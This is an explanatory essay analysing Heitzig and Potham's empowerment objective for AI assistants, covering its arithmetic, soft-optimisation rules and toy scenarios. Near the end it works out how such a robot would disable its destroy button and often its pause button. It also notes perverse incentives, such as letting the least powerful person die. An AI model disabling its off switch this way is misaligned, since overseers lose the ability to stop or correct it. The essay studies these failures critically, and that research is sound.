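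A person's weight shrinks towards zero as their power grows. This follows from a requirement that adding an all-powerful person to the group must leave P unchanged. Suppose one person has 20 bits, or about a million options, and another has 1 bit. At ξ = 1, the robot would cut the first person to 5 bits, or 32 options, to raise the second to 1.1 bits. P still rises with each person's power, so the rule does not reward taking power away when nobody else gains, but it gives the robot very little reason to help someone who already dominates everyone else.

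A harder problem is that people's power is interdependent. An employer or an official may have many options because they can close off other people's. The robot's predictions of what others will do should capture part of this, but Heitzig and Potham leave the study of people's power over each other for later. P also omits power that only a group has, such as workers' ability to strike, except where it changes what individual members can attain. The 2026 paper suggests that one could also measure the power of every possible group, though the number of groups doubles with each added person.

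### Births, deaths and who is on the list

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) describes population ethics as the moral assessment of populations by their size and aggregate welfare. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics to arise in very large settings, but under their formula these questions arise even in a household.

If adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, then adding anyone else must lower P. Two parents with 3 bits each have a P of 2 at ξ = 1. If they have a child with 1 bit, P falls to 0.42. Once the child also has 3 bits, P is 1.42, still less than before the birth. All three would need 12 options each, instead of 8, to bring P back to 2. Therefore, a robot that maximises P and can influence whether people have children has a reason to discourage people from having them, unless a larger family gives its members enough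 new options.

Dividing the sum inside the logarithm by the number of people would remove the penalty for a newcomer who is as powerful as everyone else. But an all-powerful newcomer would then raise the score, which would violate the requirement. The robot would still lose points for most newborns, who have far fewer options than adults.

Deaths create a worse problem. In a group with 0, 3 and 3 bits, P is −0.32. If the person with 0 bits dies and the robot drops them from the list, P rises to 2. The robot would then have a reason to let the least powerful person die, contrary to the measure's purpose. If the dead stay on the list with 0 bits, each one adds the largest possible penalty at every later step. This protects the living, but it also makes each birth a permanent future loss, because everyone eventually dies. The equations assume a fixed list of people, so the designer has to decide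 in advance how to count births and deaths.

The designer also has to decide whom to include. At ξ = 1, one person with 0 bits adds as much to the sum as 1,024 people with 10 bits each. Newborns, people in a permanent coma or people not yet born could therefore dominate the total if they are included. If the designer leaves people out, their losses do not count, as with the bystander in Disempower-Grid.

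People on the list can also be treated unequally, because P compares their bits directly. If the designer describes one person's possible goals in more detail than another's, the first person appears to have more power and gets lower priority. If the robot's model wrongly treats someone as prone to mistakes, that person appears to have less power and gets more help than they need.

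## Hard and soft optimisation

Long-term power gives the robot a score for each state. To act, the robot also needs a score for each action and a rule that turns these scores into a choice. Heitzig and Potham score an action by

Q = −log₂ of the average of 2^(−L)

where the average runs over the states that might follow the action, and L is the long-term power in each. An action that is certain to lead to a state with L = 2 therefore has a Q of 2 bits.

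### From scores to choices

A hard optimiser takes the action with the highest Q. Mathematicians call this rule *argmax*, because it returns the argument (here, the action) that attains the maximum. Heitzig and Potham instead recommend a *Boltzmann policy*, also known as a softmax policy, in which the probability of each action is proportional to

2^(β_r × Q)

The robot divides each of these numbers by their sum to get probabilities that add up to one. The parameter β_r sets how strongly the robot favours better-scoring actions. With only two actions available, it has these effects:

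| β_r | Odds for an action 1 bit better | Probability of that action | Odds for an action 0.1 bits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 1.07 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 1.41 to 1 |
| Infinity | Always chosen | 100% | Always chosen |

At β_r = 5, the robot rarely makes an error that loses a full bit, but it is almost indifferent to losing a tenth of a bit. Heitzig and Potham want a finite β_r partly so that the robot explores and improves its world model, and partly to protect against flaws in the measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that this kind of protection will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. Some of Heitzig and Potham's own formal results, on commitments and off switches, assume an infinite β_r.

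### Why the score is a logarithm

In the 2025 paper, the probability of an action is proportional to X^(−β_r), a power law in which X is the expected total shortfall after the action. This is the same rule as the 2026 formula at ρ = 1, where the average of 2^(−L) is X, so Q = −log₂ X and 2^(β_r × Q) = X^(−β_r). Halving X always adds one bit to Q, whether X falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

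Heitzig and Potham chose this form so that the policy would not change if new uncertainty multiplied everyone's chances of reaching every goal by the same factor. Argmax meets this condition because the same action stays best. A soft policy also depends on how much the actions' scores differ, so it needs a score whose differences don't shrink when all the chances do.

This matters when options are delayed. Suppose the robot can give one person access to either four rooms or two, with ζ = 2, ξ = η = 1 and γ_h = 0.99. Ignoring the starting state, the scores are 2 bits and 1 bit. If the person has to wait 200 steps longer in both cases, each score falls by 5.8 bits. The difference is still 1 bit, so at β_r = 5 the odds that the robot chooses four rooms over two remain 32 to 1. If the robot applied the same softmax to the effective number of options instead of its logarithm, the odds would be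 1,024 to 1 without the delay but only 1.13 to 1 with it. Such a robot would be almost as likely to take away options that people could use only in the distant future as to preserve them.

This argument assumes that a delay only discounts what follows. If people have the same power during the wait whatever the robot does, each waiting step adds the same shortfall to both totals. For example, ignoring discounting, ten steps with a shortfall of 1 each would turn totals of 1 and 2 into 11 and 12. At β_r = 5, the odds would fall from 32:1 to about 1.5:1. The definition of C limits this effect, because someone who will be able to reach more rooms later already has more power now.

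### The person, the robot now and the robot later

Randomness can enter the robot's model of people, its own choice of action, and its forecast of what it will do later.

Lowering β_h, which describes the person, changes the robot's scores but does not make the robot act at random. A robot with a low β_h and an infinite β_r assumes that people often make mistakes when it scores its actions, then always takes the one with the best score. The two parameters also have different scales. The human formula uses powers of e and values between 0 and 1, so at β_h = 5 the odds of the person choosing one action over another cannot exceed e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The robot's scores are in bits and can differ by any amount.

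*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that Boltzmann noise does not cover all the ways people fail to act optimally. Under the Boltzmann model, people rarely make serious mistakes, but real people sometimes press the wrong button whatever the stakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore combines a Boltzmann rule with occasional choices that do not depend on the options' values.

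The parameter β_r governs what the robot does. It also affects people's power, because C depends on the robot's policy. If the robot carries out an order only 97% of the time, the person who gives the order can't fully rely on the robot, so C is lower than it would be with a hard optimiser that always obeys.

The forecast matters because an action's score includes everything the robot expects to do afterwards. Suppose the robot will have one chance to act in the hall. Picking up the key would give the person 2 bits. A thousand other actions, such as standing at different points on the floor, would each leave them with 1 bit. At β_r = 5, the robot picks up the key with probability 32 / (32 + 1,000), or about 3%.

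One step earlier, the robot chooses between going to the hall and another action that is certain to give the person 1.5 bits. If it forecasts that it will take the best action in the hall, it values going there at 2 bits and prefers it by about 6 to 1. Once there, it nearly always fails to pick up the key. If it instead averages over its own soft choices, it values the hall at only 1.02 bits and prefers the alternative by about 5 to 1.

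Heitzig and Potham's main equations use this average. However, the recipe for deep learning in the 2025 supplement uses the maximum in the forecast and a softmax in the choice. This makes the robot overconfident, because its scores are calculated as if it would make no mistakes later, although it will. Elsewhere, the supplement suggests almost the opposite, a more cautious combination of a small β_r in the forecast, so that the robot plans for its own mistakes, and a larger β_r when it acts, so that it makes fewer.

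The maximum does have a mathematical advantage, because a forecast based on it always has a single solution. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a world with two states and two actions in which a Boltzmann forecast has two solutions. At a β of 16.55, a standard learning algorithm kept moving between the two and never settled. Assuming that no state recurs gives both the model of a Boltzmann person and the robot's forecast a single solution.

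But the maximum also tends to select actions whose value the robot has overestimated by chance. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) finds that using a softmax in the forecast can reduce this bias.

### Other ways to avoid always maximising

Several other rules also stop an agent from always taking the best-scoring action, and they can behave very differently in the hall.

An *epsilon-greedy* agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any action at random. With ε = 10%, it picks up the key about 90% of the time, but when it picks at random it ignores how bad each action is. If one of the thousand alternatives scored 10 bits below the rest, this agent would still take it about once in 10,000 choices. A Boltzmann agent with β_r = 5 would take it less than once in a billion billion choices.

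An epsilon-greedy policy can also change abruptly. If a tiny correction to the estimates makes a different action the best, 90% of the probability moves to it at once, whereas a Boltzmann policy barely changes. Heitzig and Potham use a softmax when they train the robot because sudden changes in its policy would cause sudden changes in the estimates of people's power.

One of the trained assistants uses entropy-regularised learning, also called *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. An agent trained this way maximises its average score plus 1/β_r times the entropy of its choice. For a single choice, the best policy is the Boltzmann policy, so this agent also picks up the key 3% of the time. It differs in counting entropy as a benefit when it forecasts, so it values being in the hall at 3 bits, although no action there scores more than 2. This gives it a reason to go wherever it has many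 actions, even if nearly all of them do the same thing.

A *KL penalty* keeps an agent close to a reference policy. Developers often use one when they train language models on human ratings, with the untuned model as the reference. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂ [π(a) / π₀(a)], where π(a) is the new probability of action a and π₀(a) is the reference probability. If the penalty has a weight of 1/β, the best policy makes π(a) proportional to

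π₀(a) × 2^(β × Q)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. The score minus the weighted logarithm, Q − (1/β) × log₂ [π(a) / π₀(a)], must therefore be the same for every action the agent might take. Rearranging this gives the formula. That paper uses β for the weight of the penalty, while *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses it as here.

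With a reference policy that gives all 1,001 actions equal probability, the agent picks up the key 3% of the time, as before. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) describes maximum-entropy learning as the special case with a uniform reference. If the reference policy instead picks up the key half the time, the agent picks it up 97% of the time. If the reference policy never picks it up, the agent never does either, however high the score.

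When an agent makes several choices in a row, the penalty also changes how it values future states. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the value of a state as the logarithm of an average of exponentials, weighted by the reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, the hall is worth 1.01 bits, since having many actions does not in itself add value.

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser*, proposed in a 2016 paper, also starts from a reference, called the base distribution. It ranks the actions by score, keeps only the best fraction q of the base distribution, and picks at random from what remains, in proportion to the base probabilities. The base might reflect how likely a human is to take each action, according to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*,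 points out that q = 1 imitates the base, while a q close to zero gives the best action that the base takes.

A quantiliser can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If all 1,001 actions are equally likely in that distribution and q is 10%, the quantiliser picks up the key 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, it takes one of the thousand tied alternatives. Carey and Taylor order tied actions arbitrarily, so only about a hundred of them would ever occur, while a version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the probability among all of them. The quantiliser's chance of picking up the key doesn't depend on how large the key's lead is. It would still be 1% if the key were worth 50 bits more than anything else, whereas a Boltzmann agent would then pick it up almost every time.

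A *satisficer* accepts any action whose score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 bits, only picking up the key qualifies. With a threshold of 1 bit, all 1,001 actions qualify, and the rule doesn't specify which to take, so an agent that always maximises is also a satisficer. MIRI mentions the further objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because this is an effective way to reach the threshold.

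### What counts as one action?

The thousand alternatives in the hall have the same effect on the person, so a designer could also list them as a single action, "leave the key". The table shows how likely an agent following each rule is to pick up the key under each description.

| Rule | Thousand separate alternatives | One combined alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Hard optimisation | 100% | 100% |
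| Boltzmann or maximum entropy, β_r = 5 | 3% | 97% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 10% | 90% | 95% |
| KL penalty, β = 5, reference picks up the key half the time | 97% | 97% |
| Quantiliser, q = 10%, all listed actions equally likely in the base | 1% | 100% |
| Satisficer, threshold 1.5 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Satisficer, threshold 1 bit, random choice among acceptable actions | 0.1% | 50% |

Under the Boltzmann policy, the odds of choosing the key over any one alternative are 32 to 1 in both columns. This follows from Luce's choice axiom. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the axiom this way: the relative rate of choosing between two options is the same whatever else is available. But a thousand alternatives, each with 1/32 of the key's weight, together outweigh the key.

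If the best action leads n equally good alternatives by 1 bit, the odds of choosing it are 2^β_r to n. Doubling the number of alternatives therefore cancels one unit of β_r. The robot needs a β_r of about 10 to pick up the key half the time, and about 15 to do so 97% of the time. A program that chooses among a million million replies would need a β_r of about 40 to give the best reply an even chance, if that reply led the rest by 1 bit. We can therefore tell little about how strictly a robot optimises from a value such as β_r = 5 unless we know how its designer counted the actions.

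The same problem affects the model of people. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked participants to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. A Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. A robot that uses such a model could therefore misjudge someone's chances of reaching a goal just because its world model lists many versions of the same mistake.

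Bobu and colleagues solve this by dividing each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options there are. In the hall, if actions with the same effect count as fully similar, the thousand alternatives together get the weight of one action, and the robot picks up the key 97% of the time. Someone still has to decide which actions are similar, much as someone has to decide whether a library's desks are separate goals.

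A reference policy can also solve the problem, because one that leaves the key half the time does so whether the designer lists one way of leaving it or a thousand. This is probably more practical when a robot has a huge number of possible actions, because developers can learn a reference from recorded behaviour. But the robot inherits the habits of whoever supplied the recordings. If they picked up the key only once in a million times, a robot with β = 5 would do so about 32 times in a million.

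The length of a time step matters too. Suppose the robot can fetch the key now or wait one step first. If the person has 1 bit until the door opens and 2 bits from then on, and γ_r = 0.99, waiting raises the total shortfall from 25 to 25.25. At β_r = 5, the robot favours fetching the key now by only 1.05 to 1. It may dither, but this does the person little harm. Irreversible mistakes are more serious. If breaking the key deprives the person of a full bit and the robot can do so at every step, a 3% chance each time adds up to about 95% over a hundred steps. Dividing the same period into more steps gives the robot more chances to break the key, so the designer must also raise β_r to keep the overall risk the same.

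## Toy scenarios: opening doors, offering options, asking again and making commitments

Heitzig and Potham apply their score to a handful of worlds small enough to work through by hand, and in one of them they also trained a robot. The robot's model of each world is exact, so a soft robot can only do worse than a hard one by its own score. They recommend soft optimisation because models contain errors and the score misses some aspects of power. Neither problem arises here, so the examples show only the disadvantage of soft optimisation.

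Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below are for one person, with ζ = 2, ξ = η = 1 and β_r = 5. They count only the power the person has right after the robot's choice.

### Fetching the key

In the 2025 experiment, a simulated person wants to reach a particular cell of a small grid, but a locked door is in the way and only the robot can open it. The robot doesn't know which cell the person wants, so it treats every open cell as a possible goal.

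Heitzig and Potham used tabular Q-learning, in which a program stores an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards what it has just observed. In the first phase of training, the program learned how a person would head for each possible cell, and a bonus for getting closer to the cell sped up the learning. In the second, the robot learned its own table, with the person's power as its only reward. The settings were ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and discount factors of 0.99 for both the person and the robot. During training, β_r rose from 1 to 5, although a table in the supplement gives the starting value as 0.1.

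In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The hall example shows why. If we ignore the walk to each room, opening the door raises the person's power from 1 bit to 2, and a robot that stayed in the doorway would undo the gain. The score also rises before the door opens, because C depends on the robot's plans. If the robot is certain to open the door in 20 steps, C for each far room is already 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, and the person has 1.74 bits. Early in training, when the robot still acts almost at random, nearly all the gain comes when the door opens.

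A hard optimiser would take the shortest route to the key and the door, then leave the doorway at once. But Heitzig and Potham did not train one for comparison, or a robot with a different objective, so the experiment can't show how soft optimisation affected the robot's behaviour.

Judging by the formula, softness should matter quite a lot. Suppose the robot needs ten more steps to finish, and the person has 1 bit until then and 2 bits afterwards. With γ_r = 0.99, a robot with β_r = 5 favours a step in the right direction over a step in the wrong one by only about 1.09 to 1. If it drew its moves from this policy, it would wander for a long time. It would also sometimes stray back into the doorway, because blocking the person for one step does them very little harm. In a small grid it would still get the door open eventually. The published results give the order of events but not the number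 of steps, so they don't show how much the trained robots wandered.

A robot that maximises channel capacity would also open the door, since the person in the hall again has 1 bit with the door closed and 2 bits with it open. However, as with the helpers that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained, its planning horizon has to be long enough to include the person getting through. Goal-attainment capability has no fixed horizon, but a low γ_h has a similar effect to a short one. With γ_h = 0.5, a room ten steps away adds about a millionth to the sum inside the logarithm, so the robot would have almost no reason to fetch the key.

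### How many options to offer

In the second scenario, the robot chooses the length of a menu. The person then picks one of its k options, and each option achieves a different goal. The person makes Boltzmann choices, so they usually pick what they want but sometimes pick something else. The option they want has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, which gives

C = e^(β_h) / (e^(β_h) + k − 1)

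All k goals have the same C, so individual power is

I = log₂ k + ζ × log₂ C

A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance where the slope of I is zero, which is where 1/k = ζ / (e^(β_h) + k − 1). Solving for k gives the formula of Heitzig and Potham:

k = (e^(β_h) − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For a person with β_h = 2, this is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one they want | Individual power, I | Channel capacity |
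|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 10 | 45% | 1.02 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

A hard optimiser always offers six options. A robot that maximises channel capacity offers as many as it can, because channel capacity is calculated on the assumption that the person never picks the wrong option.

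A soft robot that can choose any menu length from 1 to 20 offers exactly six options only 9% of the time, and more than ten 37% of the time, because many menus close to the best one score almost as high. The loss is modest, since its menus give the person 0.97 bits on average instead of 1.09.

Heitzig and Potham present the result as a robot that avoids overwhelming people, but this behaviour depends on the choice of ζ as well as on human error. With ζ = 1, a longer menu always scores higher, however error-prone the person is. For the same person, the best menu has about 13 options at ζ = 1.5 and three at ζ = 3.

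A shorter menu can also make people less likely to get what they want. Suppose there are 20 things the person might want, all equally likely. With the full menu, they get the right one 28% of the time. Because all goals count equally, the robot has no basis for choosing which six options to keep, so the short menu contains the right one 30% of the time. When it does, the person picks it 60% of the time, so their overall chance of getting what they want is 18%. The robot prefers the short menu because it makes six goals fairly reliable, even though it puts the other 14 out of reach.

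The set-up also rules out better ways of presenting a long list. With 36 options on one menu, the person has 0.13 bits. If the robot could sort them into six groups of six and let the person choose a group first, the person would have 1.02 bits, ignoring the delay. That is almost as much as with only six options, and the robot wouldn't have to remove any.

### Asking for confirmation

In the third scenario, the person wants the robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong order with probability ε each time. The robot commits in advance to a number k and acts only after the person has given the same order k times in a row. If k = 1, it obeys immediately, and if k = 2, it asks for confirmation once. If the k orders do not all match, the robot and the person start again.

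All k orders are right with probability p = (1 − ε)^k, and all are wrong with probability ε^k. In the remaining cases, which have probability q, there is another round. Each round takes k steps, so the discounted chance that the person gets what they want is

C = γ_h^k × p / (1 − γ_h^k × q)

With γ_h = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, the results are:

| Orders in a row | Robot does the wrong thing | Average number of orders | C |
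|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The hard optimiser asks back once. A second question would prevent nearly all of the remaining mistakes, but the harm from the extra delay would slightly outweigh that benefit.

The 2025 paper uses the same numbers but concludes that the robot asks back twice, because its formula discounts only the failed rounds. The final, successful round therefore adds no delay, however many orders it contains. C is 0.900, 0.984 and 0.988 for one, two and three orders, so three is best. The 2026 version also discounts the successful round. This is more consistent with the definition of C, which counts every step before the person reaches the goal as a delay.

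The robot asks a more patient person more questions. At γ_h = 0.999 the best number of orders rises to three, while at γ_h = 0.9 the robot obeys immediately. As the person's error rate increases, the number of questions first rises and then falls. With γ_h = 0.99, the robot doesn't ask back if the person errs 1% of the time, asks once at 10%, twice at 30%, and only once at 48%. Someone who errs nearly half the time will often fail to confirm a correct order, so extra questions mostly add rounds.

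If a soft robot can require between one and five orders before obeying, it asks the person to repeat the order exactly once about 26% of the time. It obeys the first order 12% of the time and requires five orders 16% of the time. As with the menu, most of its mistakes are minor, though a person may mind having to give the same order five times.

These figures assume that the robot's objective covers only the person's present power. If the action is irreversible, a robot whose objective also covers later power has another reason to ask, because the person keeps the choice until the robot acts. Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to ask more often. It does not stall forever, since an order that the robot never carries out gives the person no power. But it could ask more often than is best for carrying out the order, to keep the decision open.

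The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is reasonable for slips of the finger. But someone who has misunderstood what A does will confirm the wrong order every time, and an explanation would help them more than another question.

A robot that maximises channel capacity gains nothing by asking a person to repeat an order. A person who never errs can choose between A and B whether the robot requires one order or five, so the capacity is 1 bit either way. Heitzig and Potham add that if the robot discounts later influence, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, it obeys right away. Under that measure, an order given by mistake still counts as influence, because the outcome depends on it.

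### Labelling the buttons

The same kind of promise can make the robot easier to use. In the fourth scenario, the person wants the robot to do one of two tasks, A or B. The robot moves first. It can do A or B straight away, commit to what each of two buttons will mean, or wait without committing. The person then presses a button, and the robot does a task. It must keep any commitment it has made.

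Without a commitment, the cautious person in the 2025 model presses a button at random. They therefore get the task they want only half the time, even if the robot secretly plans to do A after button 1 and B after button 2. The table assumes β_h = 5 and omits the option of pressing nothing.

| What the robot does | C for task A | C for task B | Individual power, I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A straight away | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
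| Waits, then does A whatever the person presses | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Waits, then follows a secret plan for the buttons | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Commits to a meaning for each button | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 bits |

The hard optimiser commits to what each button means. Either button can mean A, as long as the person knows which one does. This result doesn't depend on the odd assumption that people expect the worst. Heitzig and Potham show that if the person instead expects the robot to choose A or B at random, both buttons still look equally good without a commitment, and the person still has to guess.

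The result depends on the person being fairly competent. At ζ = 2, the commitment beats doing A straight away only if the person presses the right button at least 71% of the time. Below that, the robot does one of the tasks without asking, even if the person would choose correctly more often than not. With ζ = 1, the threshold would be 50%. So a robot that strongly prefers reliable goals will take the decision away from a user it expects to make frequent mistakes.

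A soft robot with β_r = 5 makes one of the two commitments about 97% of the time, and otherwise nearly always does a task without asking. It does much better here than with the menu, because the alternatives are few and clearly worse. It commits less reliably if it also gives weight to the future. If γ_r = 0.99 and the person has 0 bits forever once the robot has done a task, the commitment improves only one step in a long series, and the odds of making it rather than doing A straight away fall from 30:1 to about 1.02:1.

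Once a soft robot has made a binding commitment, however, it has only one permitted response to each button, so it can no longer pick the wrong task by chance, whatever its β_r. This gives it an additional reason to commit, which a hard optimiser lacks.

A channel-capacity maximiser would be indifferent between labelling the buttons and following the secret plan, because in both cases each button leads to a different task and the capacity is 1 bit. As with the keypad code, the capacity doesn't depend on whether the person knows which button leads to which task.

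### What the commitment theorem proves

Heitzig and Potham generalise the example with a theorem about a hard optimiser and a single, perfectly rational person. The robot can commit at the start to any policy that has no randomness. The person considers every action possible that the robot has not ruled out, and none of their goals concerns whether the robot commits. The theorem states that the robot does best by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. The main argument has three steps:

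1. If the robot commits to that policy, it behaves exactly as it would have without the commitment.
2. The person now knows how the robot will behave. They could still act as before, so for every goal they do at least as well.
3. No value of C falls, and long-term power rises with every C, so the commitment scores at least as high as making none.

The commitment scores strictly higher whenever the person would act differently if they knew the robot's plans. This is a good general reason for a robot to be open about what it will do.

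But the two-button game is a counterexample to the theorem's further claim that no other commitment is better. Without labels, the person presses at random, so the robot's best plan is to do A (or B) whichever button is pressed. Committing to that plan still leaves the person with 0 bits, whereas committing to a meaning for each button gives a perfectly rational person 1 bit. The error in the proof is to use the original plan to judge how well the person's behaviour under another commitment works, when that behaviour should be judged against the other commitment.

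The three steps therefore prove that a hard optimiser loses nothing by announcing its plans to one rational person. To find the most useful commitment, it has to compare the policies it could announce and work out how people would respond to each.

That comparison is hard when there are many goals and only a few buttons. Suppose the person might want tea, coffee, an atlas or a dictionary, and the robot has two buttons. If the robot labels them "make tea" and "make coffee", the person can get two of the four (1 bit). If it labels them "set out hot drinks" and "fetch the reference books", the person can get any of the four (2 bits).

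Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to find such labels, adapted from k-means clustering, a standard way to group data. The robot starts with one randomly chosen goal for each button and finds the best policy for that goal. It then assigns every goal to the button whose policy serves it best, finds the best policy for each new group, and repeats until the groups barely change. They call this an approximation and give no guarantee that the final groups are the best. A "button" can also be a spoken command, so the procedure would give the robot a small vocabulary of orders it reliably obeys.

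### Driving on the right

People get some of the predictability they need from social norms, which exist before the robot arrives. In the last scenario, each driver on a road can keep right or left. Two drivers who meet pass safely if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and crash otherwise.

The robot has no rule about traffic. In its model of people, most drivers expect others to keep right, so it predicts that these drivers will keep right too. Suppose an oncoming driver keeps right 95% of the time, and has 3 bits after passing safely and 0 bits after a crash. Keeping right then scores 2.57 bits for the robot, and keeping left scores 0.06 bits. The hard optimiser therefore always keeps right.

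At β_r = 5, a soft robot favours the right by about 5,800 to 1. The risk in a single decision is small, but a robot that chooses afresh each time and meets 100 cars a day will be on the wrong side about once every two months. Doubling β_r to 10 changes the odds to about 34 million to 1. Softness mattered little in the menu and confirmation examples because choosing a near-best option made little difference. Here the robot has only two choices and one usually causes a crash, so even a small probability of choosing it is hard to accept.

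Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that meets one person on an empty road. If the person has no habit of keeping right and the robot has not committed to a side, the modelled person picks a side at random, and crashes are common. Committing to either side solves this equally well. If the person does have the habit, committing to the right is better. For example, suppose the person keeps right out of habit a fifth of the time and otherwise makes a Boltzmann choice with β_h = 5. With the same 3 bits and 0 bits as before, the robot scores 2.95 bits if it commits to the right, 1.71 if it commits to the left, and 1.07 if it keeps right without a commitment. The robot therefore announces that it will follow the norm of keeping right, and does so.

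A robot that maximises the other driver's channel capacity would be indifferent between the two sides, because the other driver could match either choice and capacity doesn't depend on their habits or expectations.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) list norm-following among the behaviours they expect but do not formally analyse. They expect it only for norms that generally help people reach their goals, and only if the robot correctly models people's expectations. If a custom such as saying hello affects nobody's options, the score gives the robot no reason to observe it. Breaking a custom that keeps some people out of certain rooms might open doors for those people, or it might provoke others into closing more doors. The robot's choice would depend on which outcome its model predicts.

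## Toy scenarios: off switches, means of self-harm and the robot's own power

Confirming an order for the robot takes a person only a step or two, but switching the robot off deprives them of all its help, which the robot's objective counts as a loss of human power. Heitzig and Potham still expect their robot to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct and pause it, even without a separate rule requiring this.

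### Pause and destroy buttons

In the test case, one person lives with a robot that has two buttons. One pauses or restarts the robot, and the other destroys it. The robot can disable or re-enable either button while it is running. The person has x options without the robot's help and a larger number, y, with it. In the 2025 version, each working button adds one goal that the person can attain.

| State | Person's options |
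|---|---|
| Running, neither button works | y |
| Running, pause button works | y + 1 |
| Running, both buttons work | y + 2 |
| Paused, pause button works | x + 1 |
| Paused, both buttons work | x + 2 |
| Destroyed | x |

The robot can keep both buttons disabled, keep only the pause button working, or keep both working. It expects the person to have it paused at any given step with probability p if the pause button works, and to destroy it with probability q if the destroy button works. With ξ = η = 1, a person with N options adds a shortfall of 1/N at each step, and the robot looks for the policy with the smallest discounted total shortfall.

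Suppose y = 100, x = 90, γ_r = 0.99, p = 5% and q = 1%. The total shortfall is 1.000 with both buttons disabled, 0.995 with only the pause button working, and 1.048 with both working. A hard optimiser therefore leaves the pause button working and disables the other one.

Pausing the robot takes away ten of the person's options. In the equations, the person decides again at each step whether the robot should run, so most pauses last barely more than one step. Destroying the robot removes the same ten options permanently, which counts about as much as losing them for 100 steps when γ_r = 0.99. Each working button adds only one option. With these numbers, the robot would tolerate a working destroy button only if q were below about 0.09% per step.

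The 2026 paper reports that for y = 100, x = 90 and γ_r = 0.99, the robot keeps the pause button working if p is below about 1/11. This limit is for short pauses, and would fall to about 1% if they lasted ten steps on average.

The 2025 paper's conclusion is more optimistic than its equations support. Heitzig and Potham state that, for y = 100 and p = q = 1%, the robot disables both buttons only if the person has about one option without it, but their formula gives about 49. A robot that roughly doubles someone's options would therefore disable its pause button even if the person wanted it paused only 1% of the time.

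### Goals or bits?

The two papers use the same arithmetic, but x and y are numbers of goals in the 2025 paper and bits in the 2026 paper. A working pause button adds one bit because it gives the person an independent yes-or-no choice. However, the 2026 proof still uses 1/y as the shortfall, which is correct only if y is a number of goals. For a person with y bits, the shortfall at ξ = η = 1 is 2^(−y).

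The limit of 1/11 is therefore correct when a person's number of options rises from 90 to 100, a gain of 0.15 bits, but not when their power rises from 90 to 100 bits, which multiplies their options by 1,024.

Neither paper contains the corrected calculation, but it is short. With both buttons disabled, the shortfall is 2^(−y) at every step. With the pause button on, it is 2^(−(y+1)) while the robot runs and 2^(−(x+1)) while it is paused. The robot leaves the button on if

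(1 − γ_r × p) × 2^(−(y+1)) + γ_r × p × 2^(−(x+1)) < 2^(−y)

Multiplying both sides by 2^(y+1) and writing d for y − x, the value of the robot's help in bits, gives

γ_r × p × (2^d − 1) < 1

The table shows the highest p at which the robot leaves the pause button on, with γ_r = 0.99.

| Value of the robot's help, y − x | Published arithmetic, y = 100 | Corrected for bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit |
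| 2 | 50% | 34% |
| 5 | 19% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.0001% |

If the robot's help is worth one bit or less, the robot always leaves the button on, because being able to pause the robot is worth at least as much as the help. Above one bit, each further bit of help roughly halves the share of time the robot can expect to be paused and still leave the button on. If the help is worth ten bits and a step lasts a minute, that limit is about one minute in every 17 hours.

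A stronger aversion to bad moments makes this worse. If ξ × η is 2 instead of 1, the limit for ten bits of help falls from one in a thousand to about three in a million. The published rule is correct for bits only as ξ × η approaches zero, where the robot's objective no longer penalises inequality between people or between moments. The parameters meant to protect people from losing power also make the robot guard against being paused, because it counts each pause as a moment of low power.

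Heitzig and Potham choose p by hand, so the limit also has to be compared with a realistic value of p. In the 2025 design, the robot treats all of a person's possible goals as equally likely when it predicts what they will do. The 2026 scenario has four possible goals for the buttons, and two of them include a paused robot. A robot that weighted them equally would expect a competent person to pause it half the time. It would leave the pause button on only if its help were worth less than about 1.6 bits.

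### Is this corrigibility?

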